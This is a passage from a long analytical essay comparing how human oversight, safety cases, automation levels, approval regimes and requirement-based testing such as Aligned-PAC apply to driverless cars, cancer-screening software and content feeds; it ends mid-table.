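A person can also make a good system worse by overruling it when it is right. Let q be the share of cases the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the person catches, and f the share of correct outputs that the person wrongly changes. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, oversight helps only when:

q × c > (1 − q) × f

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly changes 0.5% of correct outputs. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, the reviewer prevents 20 errors per 1,000 cases and adds about 5. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, the reviewer prevents 4 and still adds about 5. As systems improve, reviewers have to become more accurate to remain worthwhile, even though their work gets duller and they get less practice. Where a missed error is much worse than a needless correction, as in tumour detection,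 a reviewer remains worthwhile at lower system error rates.

Few organisations know their own value of c, but they could measure it. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. A screening programme could do the same with old mammograms of known cancers that the software missed. If radiologists find few of these cancers, the programme should change how they work before relying on them as a safeguard. For example, it could have them read each mammogram before seeing the software's result.

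Without such evidence, naming a person as the overseer may mainly determine who takes the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker instead.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is the clearest case of a person failing to catch a system's mistake in time. An Uber self-driving test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path, and it alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking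 at a phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber.

Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. But Uber had stopped putting a second person in the car and had chosen to depend on one person's unbroken attention, which people are known to be bad at maintaining. Punishing Vasquez did not address that choice. A Florida jury divided responsibility differently in 2025, after a driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for a dropped phone and crashed, killing a woman. It held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

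Companies have more reason to design oversight that works if they stay liable when it fails, as Nolla does under its agreement with Utah. Platforms have the least reason, because a user who can't get rid of upsetting videos usually keeps scrolling and may blame themselves for not finding the right button.

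## What has already been carried from one domain to another?

Researchers and regulators have often taken a method from medicine or driving and applied it to other kinds of AI. Many AI ethics codes use the principles of medical ethics, and some radiologists and dentists classify their software by levels of automation first defined for cars. These methods tend to work less well when the new field lacks something they relied on in the original field, such as a licensing board.

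### Medical principles in AI ethics codes

Medical ethics commonly uses four principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for autonomy, and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly). In *AI4People* (2018), Floridi, Cowls and colleagues compared these with 47 principles from six AI ethics documents and found that the four fitted AI surprisingly well. They added only one, explicability, meaning that people should be able to understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it.

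In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) doubted that the principles of medical ethics would achieve as much in AI as in medicine. Two of his four reasons concern doctors' duties and their profession's history. First, doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and must put the patient's interests first, while AI companies owe their main duty to shareholders. Second, medicine has centuries of norms about what a good doctor does, which the profession has revised after its worst failures, such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

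Mittelstadt's other two reasons are that medicine has tested ways of applying its principles, such as ethics committees for difficult cases, and that negligent doctors can lose the right to practise. A software engineer expelled by their professional association, by contrast, can usually keep working. He cites a study in which a leading computing association's ethics code had little effect on engineers' everyday decisions, and a meta-analysis that found codes change behaviour only when organisations enforce them and make them part of their culture.

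For the three systems, his comparison might look like this:

| What medicine has | Driving system | Diagnostic system | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to put the client first | No, but the company must also protect people outside the car | The doctor has it, the software company doesn't | No |
| Long-standing norms | Traffic law and safety engineering | Medical norms, through the doctor | Few of its own |
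| Tested ways to apply principles | Hazard analysis, for safety | Clinical trials and ethics committees | Mostly research projects |
| Sanctions | Recalls and lost permits | Recalls, and lost licences for doctors | Fines and lawsuits, mostly recent |

Without shared norms, people can agree on a principle and still disagree about what to build. In medicine, respect for autonomy led to rules on informed consent. A platform that recommends content could claim to respect autonomy by showing people what they click on, showing them what they say they want, or letting them turn the ranking off.

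Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, agrees that medicine and AI development are not much alike as professions. But Ratti argues that the principles don't depend on that similarity, because they come from a common morality that applies to all human conduct, including writing software. This doesn't answer Mittelstadt, who was asking what makes people follow the principles. A platform can still harm its users even if it has a moral duty not to and has signed a code that says so.

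Another reply is that principles can change a profession's culture before anybody has worked out detailed rules. Doctors who once assumed they knew best now expect to explain the options and ask for consent. But courts, medical schools and ethics committees supported that change, so it is weak evidence that a list of principles alone would change a technology company.

Other critics think the principles are too general. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) points out that ethicists in medicine, translation and other fields derive duties from the work itself. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) objects to treating AI as a new area of ethics that needs its own principles. A hospital that adopts a cancer detector already has detailed norms about consent and confidentiality, and a short list of AI principles may add little to them.

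Part of Mittelstadt's argument is out of date, because since 2019 the EU has passed the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and an American jury has found two platforms negligent. These laws and the verdict put pressure on companies, as he wanted. He thought AI ethics focused too much on individual developers and too little on their employers. He also proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI, starting with systems such as police facial recognition.

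### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Levels of Autonomous Radiology*, adapted the levels to reading scans, and Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, adapted them to dental care. The upper levels compare as follows:

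| Level | Driving | Radiology | Dentistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches | The software assists, and the radiologist approves every diagnosis | The software recommends, and the dentist approves |
| 3 | The car drives in set conditions, and a person takes over when asked | The software diagnoses in set conditions, and a radiologist covers the rest | The software carries out a task that the dentist starts and can stop |
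| 4 | The car drives in set conditions with nobody on standby | The software decides, and asks for help with complex cases | The software runs several steps, and the dentist checks at set points |
| 5 | The car can drive anywhere a person could | The software handles the whole case, including the report | The software works alone, but only in a highly restricted setting |

The same level number can mean different things in driving and dentistry. Level 5 in driving has no limits on place or weather, while Shujaat's level 5 might be a mobile unit that does only simple dental treatment. Such a unit is closer to a driverless taxi, which is level 4 because it works only in certain areas.

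The driving levels suit a single continuous task that a car and a driver divide between them. Diagnosis consists of several tasks, often with different people responsible for each. In the MASAI trial, the software was at about level 2 for finding cancer, because a radiologist decided whether to recall the woman. It was closer to level 4 for deciding how many radiologists would read the images, because its score assigned most women's images to only one and nobody had to approve each assignment. Calling the whole system "level 2" would hide the removal of the second radiologist, the change that most affects a woman whose cancer the first radiologist misses.

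Shujaat deals with this by giving each task its own level. He also considers whether anyone can undo the result, which the driving levels leave out. A dentist can correct a badly planned step in straightening teeth, but can't put back bone that a robot has drilled away. He describes the framework as conceptual, and nobody has yet tested it in practice.

A more radical answer is to stop rating autonomy with a single number. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, a 2017 report from the International Electrotechnical Commission rates medical equipment on four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. Researchers in surgical robotics later simplified this into another scale from 0 to 5. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) again warns that a single label hides important differences, and recommends describing the robot,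 the AI, the workflow and the human's authority separately.

Because the levels are numbered, readers may also assume that a higher one is better. Ghuwalewala and colleagues, some of whom worked for a medical imaging company, call full automation the "ultimate stage" of radiology. Yet they conclude that replacing doctors could be detrimental, even if replacing drivers makes sense. They expect radiologists to keep the final decision. In surgery, automation has advanced slowly. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports that 86% of the surgical robots the FDA has cleared are at level 1, where the surgeon controls the instruments, and only 6% are at level 3.

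A content feed would already be near the top of any scale of automation, since it chooses posts without human review, but such a scale doesn't measure whether the feed optimizes for the right aim.

### Operating domains for diagnostic software

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that claims about a system's safety apply to its operational design domain, so detecting when the system has left that domain is important. Shujaat's version for dentistry, the "clinical operating domain", covers the setting, type of patient, procedure, available imaging, reasons not to use the system, and how long a mistake remains reversible.

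Medical device makers already have to state what their product is for and which patients it suits. The idea from driving adds a check during use. For software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, a simple domain might be:

| Condition | Inside the domain | How to check | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 or over | Patient's record | No result, and a radiologist reads the image as usual |
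| Scanner | Models included in the validation tests | Data stored with the image | No result until the hospital has tested that model |
| Image quality | Both lungs fully visible, no serious blur | Automatic quality check | No result, and staff decide whether to repeat the X-ray |
| Use | Second opinion after a radiologist's reading | Hospital audit | The hospital changes how staff use it |

The last condition resembles a real one for the chest X-ray tool qXR-Detect. Users must not treat the tool's output as the primary interpretation, according to a page by the consultancy Innolitics based on an FDA clearance letter. Software can check a patient's age, but it can't easily verify that a radiologist looked properly at the image first.

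A diagnostic system can often refuse a case more safely than a car can. A car caught in fog on a motorway still has to reach somewhere safe, while X-ray software can give no result. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) recommends this kind of refusal, to help users who submit the wrong image and to protect patients from a model's guesses about images unlike its training data.

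Refusal creates extra work for people, though. Imagine that 300 of 10,000 X-rays are unsuitable, and that the automatic check catches 90% of them but also rejects 2% of the suitable ones. It stops 270 unsuitable images, lets the other 30 through and rejects 194 that the software could have read. Radiologists have to read those 464 rejected images without help. A large hospital may be able to manage that, but a rural clinic may have no radiologist to read them, and may have bought the software for that reason.

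Some limits are also hard to write down. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to landing aircraft by camera, points out that developers often use machine learning because they can't specify every condition. The limits they do write for the whole system may not match the data the model can handle. A 40-year-old woman who has had a lung removed could meet the age and scanner conditions above, but the model may not have been trained on any X-ray like hers.

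Ghuwalewala and colleagues describe a similar problem with a COVID-19 detector. It did extremely well on Chinese data but worse on German data, where the patients were different.

A model can be outside its domain even when every image it receives is ordinary. If it catches 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, about 67% of its alarms are correct in a clinic where one patient in ten has pneumonia. In a screening programme where one person in a hundred has it, only about 15% are correct. Checking each image would not reveal the problem, so someone has to monitor how common the disease is among the people tested.

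### Safety cases and the York methods

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the regulator set goals and the companies, which knew their technology best, had to show how they met them. Other British industries followed after disasters on an oil platform and the railways. UN rules now require a safety case for driving systems.

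Safety cases depend on companies that look for their own mistakes and on reviewers who can reject a weak argument. Without these, a safety case can become mere paperwork, as an official review warned after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues advocate safety cases but acknowledge critics' point that there is little robust evidence of how well they work as regulation. Industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible.

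Researchers at the University of York have adapted safety cases to AI. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out their first method, which covers the machine-learning part of a system. Developers produce evidence at each of six stages: defining the part's role, setting its safety requirements, collecting data, training the model, testing it and putting it into the larger system.

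The method links a danger on the road to a requirement for the model. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second might need half a second to respond and brake at 7 metres per second squared. It would cover 7.5 metres before braking and 16.1 metres while braking, so the model must recognise pedestrians from at least 24 metres away. The developers then have to show that the training data include enough pedestrians at that distance, and that the model detects them in tests. A high average score across all pedestrians wouldn't be enough, because it could come from pedestrians close to the car.

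*Ergo, SMIRK is safe* applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and describes the 34 pieces of evidence that AMLAS requires. The system ran only in a simulator and in a very narrow domain, so the paper shows that developers can complete a safety case, but not how difficult this would be for a car in city traffic.

The medical example is the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* used AMLAS to link hazards for patients to requirements for the model. Habli and colleagues give the example of a drug that raises blood pressure being given to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The developers defined four such hazards and retrained the system with penalties for unsafe recommendations. On stored patient records, the retrained version was safer and performed no worse, but this evaluation did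 not test its use in patient care.

Much of medicine's safety depends on people adapting at the bedside. Habli and colleagues describe intensive-care nurses who should have a written prescription before giving a drug, but sometimes go ahead without one in an emergency because the doctor is too busy to write it. Software that required an electronic prescription would follow the official procedure but could delay urgent treatment. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (2026) finds that AMLAS and a related method for diagnosis don't fully address how clinicians interact with the AI. This is a serious omission, because radiologists in experiments often accepted the software's mistakes.

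York's ethics assurance argument, PRAISE, adds the four medical principles to the safety case, with transparency in a supporting role. It gives the principles some of the structure that Mittelstadt found lacking, because developers must back each claim with reasons and evidence. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) tries it on a hypothetical robotaxi service. The 2025 BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded", then combines York's methods into one structure:

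| Part of the argument | What the developers must show |
|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed |
| Whole system | The system is safe enough throughout its life, both inside and outside its intended setting |
| Model | The model meets the safety requirements that come from the whole system |

The ethics part also requires developers to rule out unacceptable combinations of roles, such as a group that bears risk and gets no benefit. With robotaxis, cyclists could be such a group. The company could answer that cyclists benefit if the taxis make the roads safer, but it would need figures on injuries to cyclists, because a fall in total injuries could come entirely from fewer injuries to passengers.

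*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, reports that developers of the most advanced general AI models have also begun to use safety cases. In these cases, developers usually assess whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, without specifying where people will use it. This omits an essential part of a traditional safety case, which covers a specific use in a specific environment. The BIG argument therefore treats evidence about the general model as only one part of the safety case for a product.

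A recommender's safety case would need a main claim too. One possibility is: "For people aged 13 to 17, this feed causes no more serious harm than a chronological feed." The company would then have to support narrower claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Users rarely see long runs of videos about self-harm | Records of what the feed showed | Deciding which videos count and how long is too long |
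| The feed doesn't reduce sleep | A randomised trial | Recruiting enough teenagers |
| The feed doesn't increase hostility between groups | A trial across whole communities | Agreeing how much hostility is acceptable |

Even the main claim's comparison between a ranked feed and a chronological one is debatable. Facebook's arrival at American colleges made students' mental health worse before the site ranked posts by predicted engagement, so a ranked feed could be no worse than a chronological one and still be harmful. The company could instead compare its users with teenagers who don't use the platform, but then it would be defending social media as a whole and not just its ranking.

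### Approval, trials and incident reports

The lawyer Andrew Tutt has proposed an "FDA for Algorithms", a new American agency that would classify algorithms on a standard scale and approve some types before sale. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) lists his examples of risky uses, including self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and power grids. The agency would add little for most diagnostic software, which the FDA already reviews, but would greatly change how American driving systems reach the road.

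More recent proposals concern the most capable general models. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering an approval system for them. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell were more cautious the same year, pointing out that regulators may struggle to define the product, that nobody can yet estimate some of the harms, and that many organisations share responsibility for one system.

A drug keeps the same formula after its trial, but a feed depends on a prediction model, a set of weights, several filters and whatever people post that day. If a platform adjusted its ranking every week, the ranking would change about 26 times during a six-month trial.

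Drug companies run trials largely because they can't sell a drug without them. The United States began requiring evidence of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Platforms already know how to assign users at random, but don't face the same requirements for evidence or consent.

For a week in 2012, researchers reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the Facebook feeds of 689,003 users. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote very slightly more negative ones. When the results came out in 2014, many people objected that the users hadn't knowingly agreed to take part. The researchers had treated users' agreement to Facebook's general data policy as consent, but a hospital could not rely on such a general agreement to enroll patients in a drug trial.

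The EU has come closest to a check before release. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for tasks such as watching videos. The European Commission opened a case because TikTok hadn't assessed the risks beforehand, as the Digital Services Act requires for such features. TikTok suspended the rewards and, in August, made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The case was quick by legal standards, but the Commission acted after the launch, and only on the rewards, not the ranking of videos.

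People have also tried to extend to AI the medical practice of reporting harm after a product's release. Device manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and the public AI Incident Database has collected cases of harm from all kinds of AI since 2020. Such reports work best when the harm is rare or has an obvious cause. If a drug raises the number of people with liver failure from 1 to 50 per million, doctors are likely to notice. If a feed raises the share of teenagers with depression from 10% to 10.5%, that adds 5,000 cases per million, but no doctor can tell which of the 105,000 depressed teenagers would have been well without the feed.

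Investigators can sometimes reconstruct a single case. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 from an act of self-harm. In 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", and that algorithms had shown her some of it without her asking. He wrote to the government and several platforms to recommend changes. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can now require platforms to provide information for an investigation into a child's death. A coroner can use that information to find out what one child saw, but estimating how much the ranking raised the risk would also require data on children who saw similar posts and came to no harm.

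## Can one alignment framework be defended for all three?

A single alignment framework for driving systems, diagnostic systems and recommenders could take three forms. The systems could all pursue the same values, such as safety and autonomy, which is the hardest form to defend. Their developers could use the same method to turn values into requirements and test them, which is the easiest to defend. Or the people affected could settle the requirements through the same kind of process, even if the results differed.

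Three cases help test these positions. A driverless car comes to a row of cones that closes its lane, but its sensors detect nobody behind them. A screening programme has to choose the probability of cancer above which its software flags a woman for further tests. A feed can show a reader a post that insults the other party's voters, and its model predicts that the post will keep the reader on the app for another ten minutes.

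### The same values

Almost everyone would agree that all three systems should avoid harm, but people who agree on that can still disagree about what each system should do. For the car at the cones, avoiding harm could mean staying out of the lane because workers rely on the closure, or edging through it because stopping on a freeway is dangerous too. In screening, a high threshold harms women whose cancers the software misses, and a low one harms healthy women who have needless biopsies. The post may make the reader angrier, but hiding it could silence an author with a fair point.

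LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, explains that the more people whose values count, the fewer specific preferences they all share. They still share words such as justice, fairness and welfare, but these are too general to serve as objectives for software. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, adds that somebody always has to judge what a general principle requires in a particular case, so choosing the right principles is only part of alignment.

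Professional rules on honesty show how much the demands of a single value can differ between fields. British guidance lets doctors withhold information if sharing it would cause the patient serious harm. American lawyers owe honesty first to the court and may not knowingly mislead it, even to help a client. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, tested whether language models respect such differences. They used 24 documents from medicine, law, finance and national security to work out what honesty, autonomy and confidentiality require in each field. They then wrote 107 scenarios, some about exceptions to the usual rule, and ran each one ten times on each of 12 models.

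The models scored 95.9% for recommending the right action, with half marks for hedged answers. But only 25.6% to 76.9% of answers, depending on the model, gave the right professional reason. On average, 46.1% of answers relied on the profession's own rules, 42.1% on a general principle and 10.7% on ordinary moral intuition.

This may support the case for shared values, since models that cited only a general principle usually still recommended the right action. A second, less encouraging experiment varied how serious the consequences were without crossing any threshold in the professional rule, so the right action stayed the same. On a doctor's duty of honesty, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% when the stakes were high and 8.8% when they were low. On medical confidentiality, ten of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30.0%. The models apparently revealed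 more when a situation looked serious, even where the rule required confidentiality.

A driving system could have a similar weakness. If it stays out of closed lanes only because it avoids hitting objects, it will handle most closures but fail where the cones are far enough apart to drive between.

The figures on reasons are less certain than those on actions. Three of the 12 language models tested also marked the answers. One marker found the right professional reason in only 28.9% of cases, while the other two found it in about half. No doctor, lawyer or other professional independently checked the reference answers. A model's stated reason may also differ from whatever produced its answer, although that doesn't affect the finding about stakes.

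### Standards that belong to a role

If general values are too vague, developers could use the standards of a particular job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system with a narrow task should meet the norms of its role instead of satisfying anyone's preferences.

They argue in part that preferences are an unreliable basis for alignment, because preferences can be incomplete, change over time, and are constructed from deeper values and reasons. Adding up many people's preferences also requires comparing how much an outcome matters to each person, and there is no agreed way to do that.

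Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that developers already use standards without calling them that. When people rate a language model's answers for training, they usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally like it. The ratings are evidence about a standard, so developers may as well aim for the standard itself. The people affected should negotiate that standard, which can differ for each kind of system. For self-driving cars, the paper's example is following the rules of the road.

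This works well for a lane closed off with cones. A good driver stays out of it even if a passenger who is late for a flight wants to drive through, and even though a survey of passengers might support doing so. The driver's role doesn't decide every case, because wind can blow cones across an open lane, and a police officer can wave traffic into a closed one. Still, disputes about these exceptions start from a rule that nearly everyone accepts.

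A diagnostic system could take on more than one role. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that nurses and physicians share the same four ethical principles, but nurses may focus on caring for the whole person and speaking up for the patient, while physicians may focus on accurate diagnosis and treatment. Similarly, screening software could act as a second reader, which should flag anything suspicious, or as an assistant that decides which women's scans need two radiologists. The role affects which errors matter most, but it doesn't determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer.

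A recommender has no settled role at all. Four possibilities lead to different treatment of the divisive post:

| Role | Main duty | What happens to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | Choose what is accurate and worth people's attention | It runs if it is true and important, however angry it makes people |
| Librarian | Help people find what they are looking for | Readers who ask for it get it, and nobody else does |
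| Shopkeeper | Stock what customers want | It goes near the front because it attracts people |
| None | Obey the law | It can go anywhere, as long as it is lawful |

Platforms have claimed something like an editor's rights in American courts. But an editor reads an article before choosing to publish it and is responsible for that choice, whereas a feed can promote a post that nobody at the company has seen. A librarian is a good model for a search box, but a feed mostly supplies posts that nobody requested. A shopkeeper fits the business better, except that advertisers, not readers, pay for the feed. Having no role beyond obeying the law would suit the company, but that is a very low standard for software that influences what hundreds of millions of people read.

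A platform could combine roles, acting as a librarian in search and a shopkeeper for comedy clips. The divisive post is difficult because it may be news, entertainment and campaigning at once. Somebody therefore has to choose the recommender's role before anyone can judge how well it performs. For driving, legislators and courts made most of that choice long before driverless cars existed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate that people may not agree on a standard. They suggest using norms that people would hypothetically accept, and they point out that disagreement matters less when a system has little effect on outsiders. In that case, each person can have a system that suits them.

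Asking who else a choice affects is a useful way to decide how much has to be the same for everyone. If a woman wants more chess videos, hardly anyone else is affected, so her feed can follow her wishes. If she wants a lower threshold for her own mammogram, the main effect on others is that it takes up radiologists' time, so a screening programme might allow some choice. Traffic cones protect a worker outside the car, so every car needs to obey them. A divisive post also affects outsiders, including the people it insults, but there is much less agreement about what they are owed.

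### Many requirements instead of one objective

In October 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed Aligned-PAC, a method that could work with any of these standards. It extends PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a theory of how many examples a program must learn from before it is likely to do well on new ones. Aligned-PAC applies the same idea to requirements. It is about whether a system that meets the requirements its developers used in training will also meet others it has never seen.

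A requirement has three parts: a loss, ℓ, which measures how badly the system does; a distribution, D, of situations in which to measure it; and a limit, τ, on the average loss. Some invented requirements for the three cases might be:

| | What counts as a loss | Situations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Entering a closed lane | Roadworks by day and night, in good and bad weather | 0% |
| Cancer detector | Missing a cancer | Women with cancer, including cancers that surface between screenings | 15% |
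| Feed | Filling over a fifth of a session with hostile political posts | Sessions of readers who often click on such posts | 2% |

Developers usually train a system to do as well as possible on one overall score. In Aligned-PAC they minimise this probability instead:

P( E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ )

Here h is the system, x is a situation drawn from D, and E[ℓ(h, x)] is the system's average loss. P is the probability that the system breaks a requirement drawn at random from the whole collection.

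Once the average loss is within the limit, reducing it further earns no further credit, so smooth routine driving can't make up for entering closed lanes. Developers can also give roadworks as much weight as they like in the collection, so even a rare hazard can still affect the score.

Pass marks are less suitable for benefits, where more is always welcome. With a limit of 15%, a cancer detector that misses 15% of cancers and one that misses 5% both pass, although the second would save more lives. Net benefit counts every extra cancer found. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a more general formula that lets developers choose another way to compare the loss with the limit, so they could reward further improvement. They would then have to decide how much improvement on one requirement may offset a failure on another.

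### Testing on requirements the system has not seen

The strongest results in the paper concern evaluation. Testers draw n new requirements at random, try the system in k new situations for each, and accept it only if its average loss is within the limit every time. Suppose that the system really breaks more than a share ε of all requirements by more than a margin γ. The probability that it passes anyway is at most:

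exp( −n × ε × (1 − e^(−2kγ²)) )

The part in the inner brackets is the minimum chance that k situations will expose a requirement the system breaks by more than γ. More requirements and more situations both make it harder for a bad system to pass.

For example, testers might want at most a 5% chance of accepting a system that breaks more than 5% of requirements by more than 5 percentage points. They would need to test 120 requirements in 139 situations each, or 16,680 situations in all. If every test correctly showed whether the system met the requirement, 60 requirements would be enough by the rule of three (3/0.05). The number doubles because 139 situations may expose a broken requirement only half the time.

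That is a manageable number for software that reads stored mammograms, although finding enough images of rare cancers could be difficult. For a car, a margin of 5 points is far too wide, because a car that should never enter a closed lane could enter one in 20. With a margin of 0.1 points, the formula requires about 347,000 situations for each requirement. If the limit is zero, a single violation is enough to fail the car, so about 693 situations per requirement are enough, or some 83,000 for all 120. A company could run these in a simulator if its simulated roadworks were realistic.

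A system as bad as the one described would have at most a 5% chance of passing. This doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good. The 5% bound holds only if the developers finish the system before testers draw the requirements. If the car fails and engineers fix it, the bound no longer holds for the same tests, so testers must draw new requirements. Koopman wants Waymo to restart its mileage count after a major update for much the same reason.

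Testers can also measure how much better a system does on its training requirements than on the whole collection. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a "mis-alignment gap" as the average squared violation over the whole collection minus the average over the training requirements. Squaring makes large violations count for more. A large gap means the system learned its training requirements without learning what they had in common. A small gap is reassuring only if the system also does well on the training requirements, since a system that does equally badly on both has no gap.

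Measuring the gap precisely takes a lot of testing. The paper's simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 situations to get within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence, on a scale where the largest possible violation is 1. A better method needs fewer situations than this one at higher precision, but doubling the precision still takes roughly four times as much testing. The paper proves that no method can avoid this increase in the worst case.

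### When the requirements conflict

Aligned-PAC also includes a training procedure. The developers train a model, give more weight to the requirements it did worst on, train another model, and repeat. The finished system picks one of these models at random each time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that this system is very likely to meet all the training requirements if some single model could meet them by a margin and each round of training works well enough.

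The guarantee applies to the average of the mixture. Suppose the limit for entering closed lanes is 0.1%, and nine of the ten models never enter one but the tenth does 1% of the time. The mixture just meets the limit, yet a road worker would be right to object to the tenth model. Developers would have to test each model separately before using such a mixture in a car.

The assumption that one model could satisfy everyone is a bigger problem for a general framework. Patients may want the software to miss at most 5% of cancers, and the hospital may want false alarms for at most 2% of healthy women. If the software isn't accurate enough to do both, the patients or the hospital will have to accept more errors than they wanted. Better software might eventually remove that conflict, but it can't reconcile readers who want the feed to demote insulting political posts with readers who consider any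 such demotion censorship.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture people's intentions remains an open problem. Every guarantee depends on the collection of requirements, including how often each kind appears. A large collection can still leave out something important if many of its requirements are nearly the same. If only 1% of the requirements concern roadworks, a car that fails all of those but meets the rest has about a 30% chance of passing all 120 tests.

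A platform could apply the mathematics correctly and still misuse the method. It could write hundreds of requirements about clicks, replies and viewing time, develop its feed using only some of them, and show that the feed also meets the rest. Like an A/B test that measures viewing time, this would show only that the feed holds people's attention.

The researchers suggest that an AI system could propose requirements and look for missing ones by examining where models fail, but they warn that it might share blind spots with the model it helps test. They also leave open how many requirements a system has to learn from before it is likely to satisfy new ones. So for now, Aligned-PAC is better developed as a way to check systems than to build them.

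### The case against portable tools

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to be wary of any method meant for every setting. It describes a "portability trap", in which a tool designed for one social context misleads people or does harm in another. Programmers learn to prize reusable code. Machine learning encourages this by grouping problems by type of task, so the same classifier seems to suit hiring, lending and criminal courts.

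The same error can have different consequences depending on the context. A hiring program that wrongly rejects an applicant ends that person's chances, while one that wrongly accepts an applicant gives the employer an extra interview to hold. A court program that wrongly rates a defendant as risky can help keep someone in jail. Selbst and colleagues add that even two courts may have different concerns about fairness. Technical methods for adapting a model to new data don't solve this, because they treat a change of context as a change in the data's statistics.

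All three cases can look like the same classification task, in which the system decides whether the lane is closed, the woman has cancer or the post is divisive. The formula for a decision threshold works for each. If missing a closure is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, the car should treat a lane as closed whenever the probability is above about 0.1%. For the post, someone who thinks missing a divisive post is as bad as wrongly demoting a harmless one would set the threshold at 50%, while someone who sees no benefit in demoting divisive posts would set it at 100% and never demote any.

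Women and doctors mostly agree that finding a dangerous cancer is good and that a false alarm is bad, but readers don't agree that demoting a divisive post is good. A platform therefore has no accepted numbers to put into the formula. If it picked 50% anyway, it could make the choice look like ordinary engineering, because the calculation is the same as in medicine.

Selbst and colleagues also object to judging a tool apart from the people who use it. A program's risk ratings might guarantee similar treatment of different racial groups if judges follow them, but that guarantee can fail if judges follow them only sometimes. Similarly, a limit on the cancers that software misses doesn't protect patients if radiologists search less carefully when they use it. Developers could handle this in Aligned-PAC by measuring the errors of the radiologist and the software together, but they would first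 have to recognize the problem.

The best reply is that a method can work in several settings if people fill in the local norms each time. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi built their scenarios this way. One template describes a competent person who chooses a worse option, and the rules of each profession determine how the professional should respond. Where the fields had no real equivalent, the researchers wrote separate scenarios. Some national security duties, for instance, are owed to an institution rather than to a patient or client.

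Selbst and colleagues could accept much of this, since they want designers to focus on process and to include people and institutions in what they design. But the reply assumes there are local norms to fill in. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi kept nine documents for medicine but only three for national security. A driverless car team can use traffic law, and a screening programme can use clinical guidelines. A feed team could borrow a code of ethics from journalists or librarians, but it would first have to decide which a feed resembles.

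### Who has to agree

LaCroix draws the conclusion that alignment is mainly a problem of governance. People should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. The argument borrows from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it. An owner may hire a manager, for example, who has different goals or knows things that the owner doesn't. LaCroix uses this to separate three sources of misalignment, which apply to the three cases as follows:

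| | Wrong objective | Missing information | Whose interests count |
|---|---|---|---|
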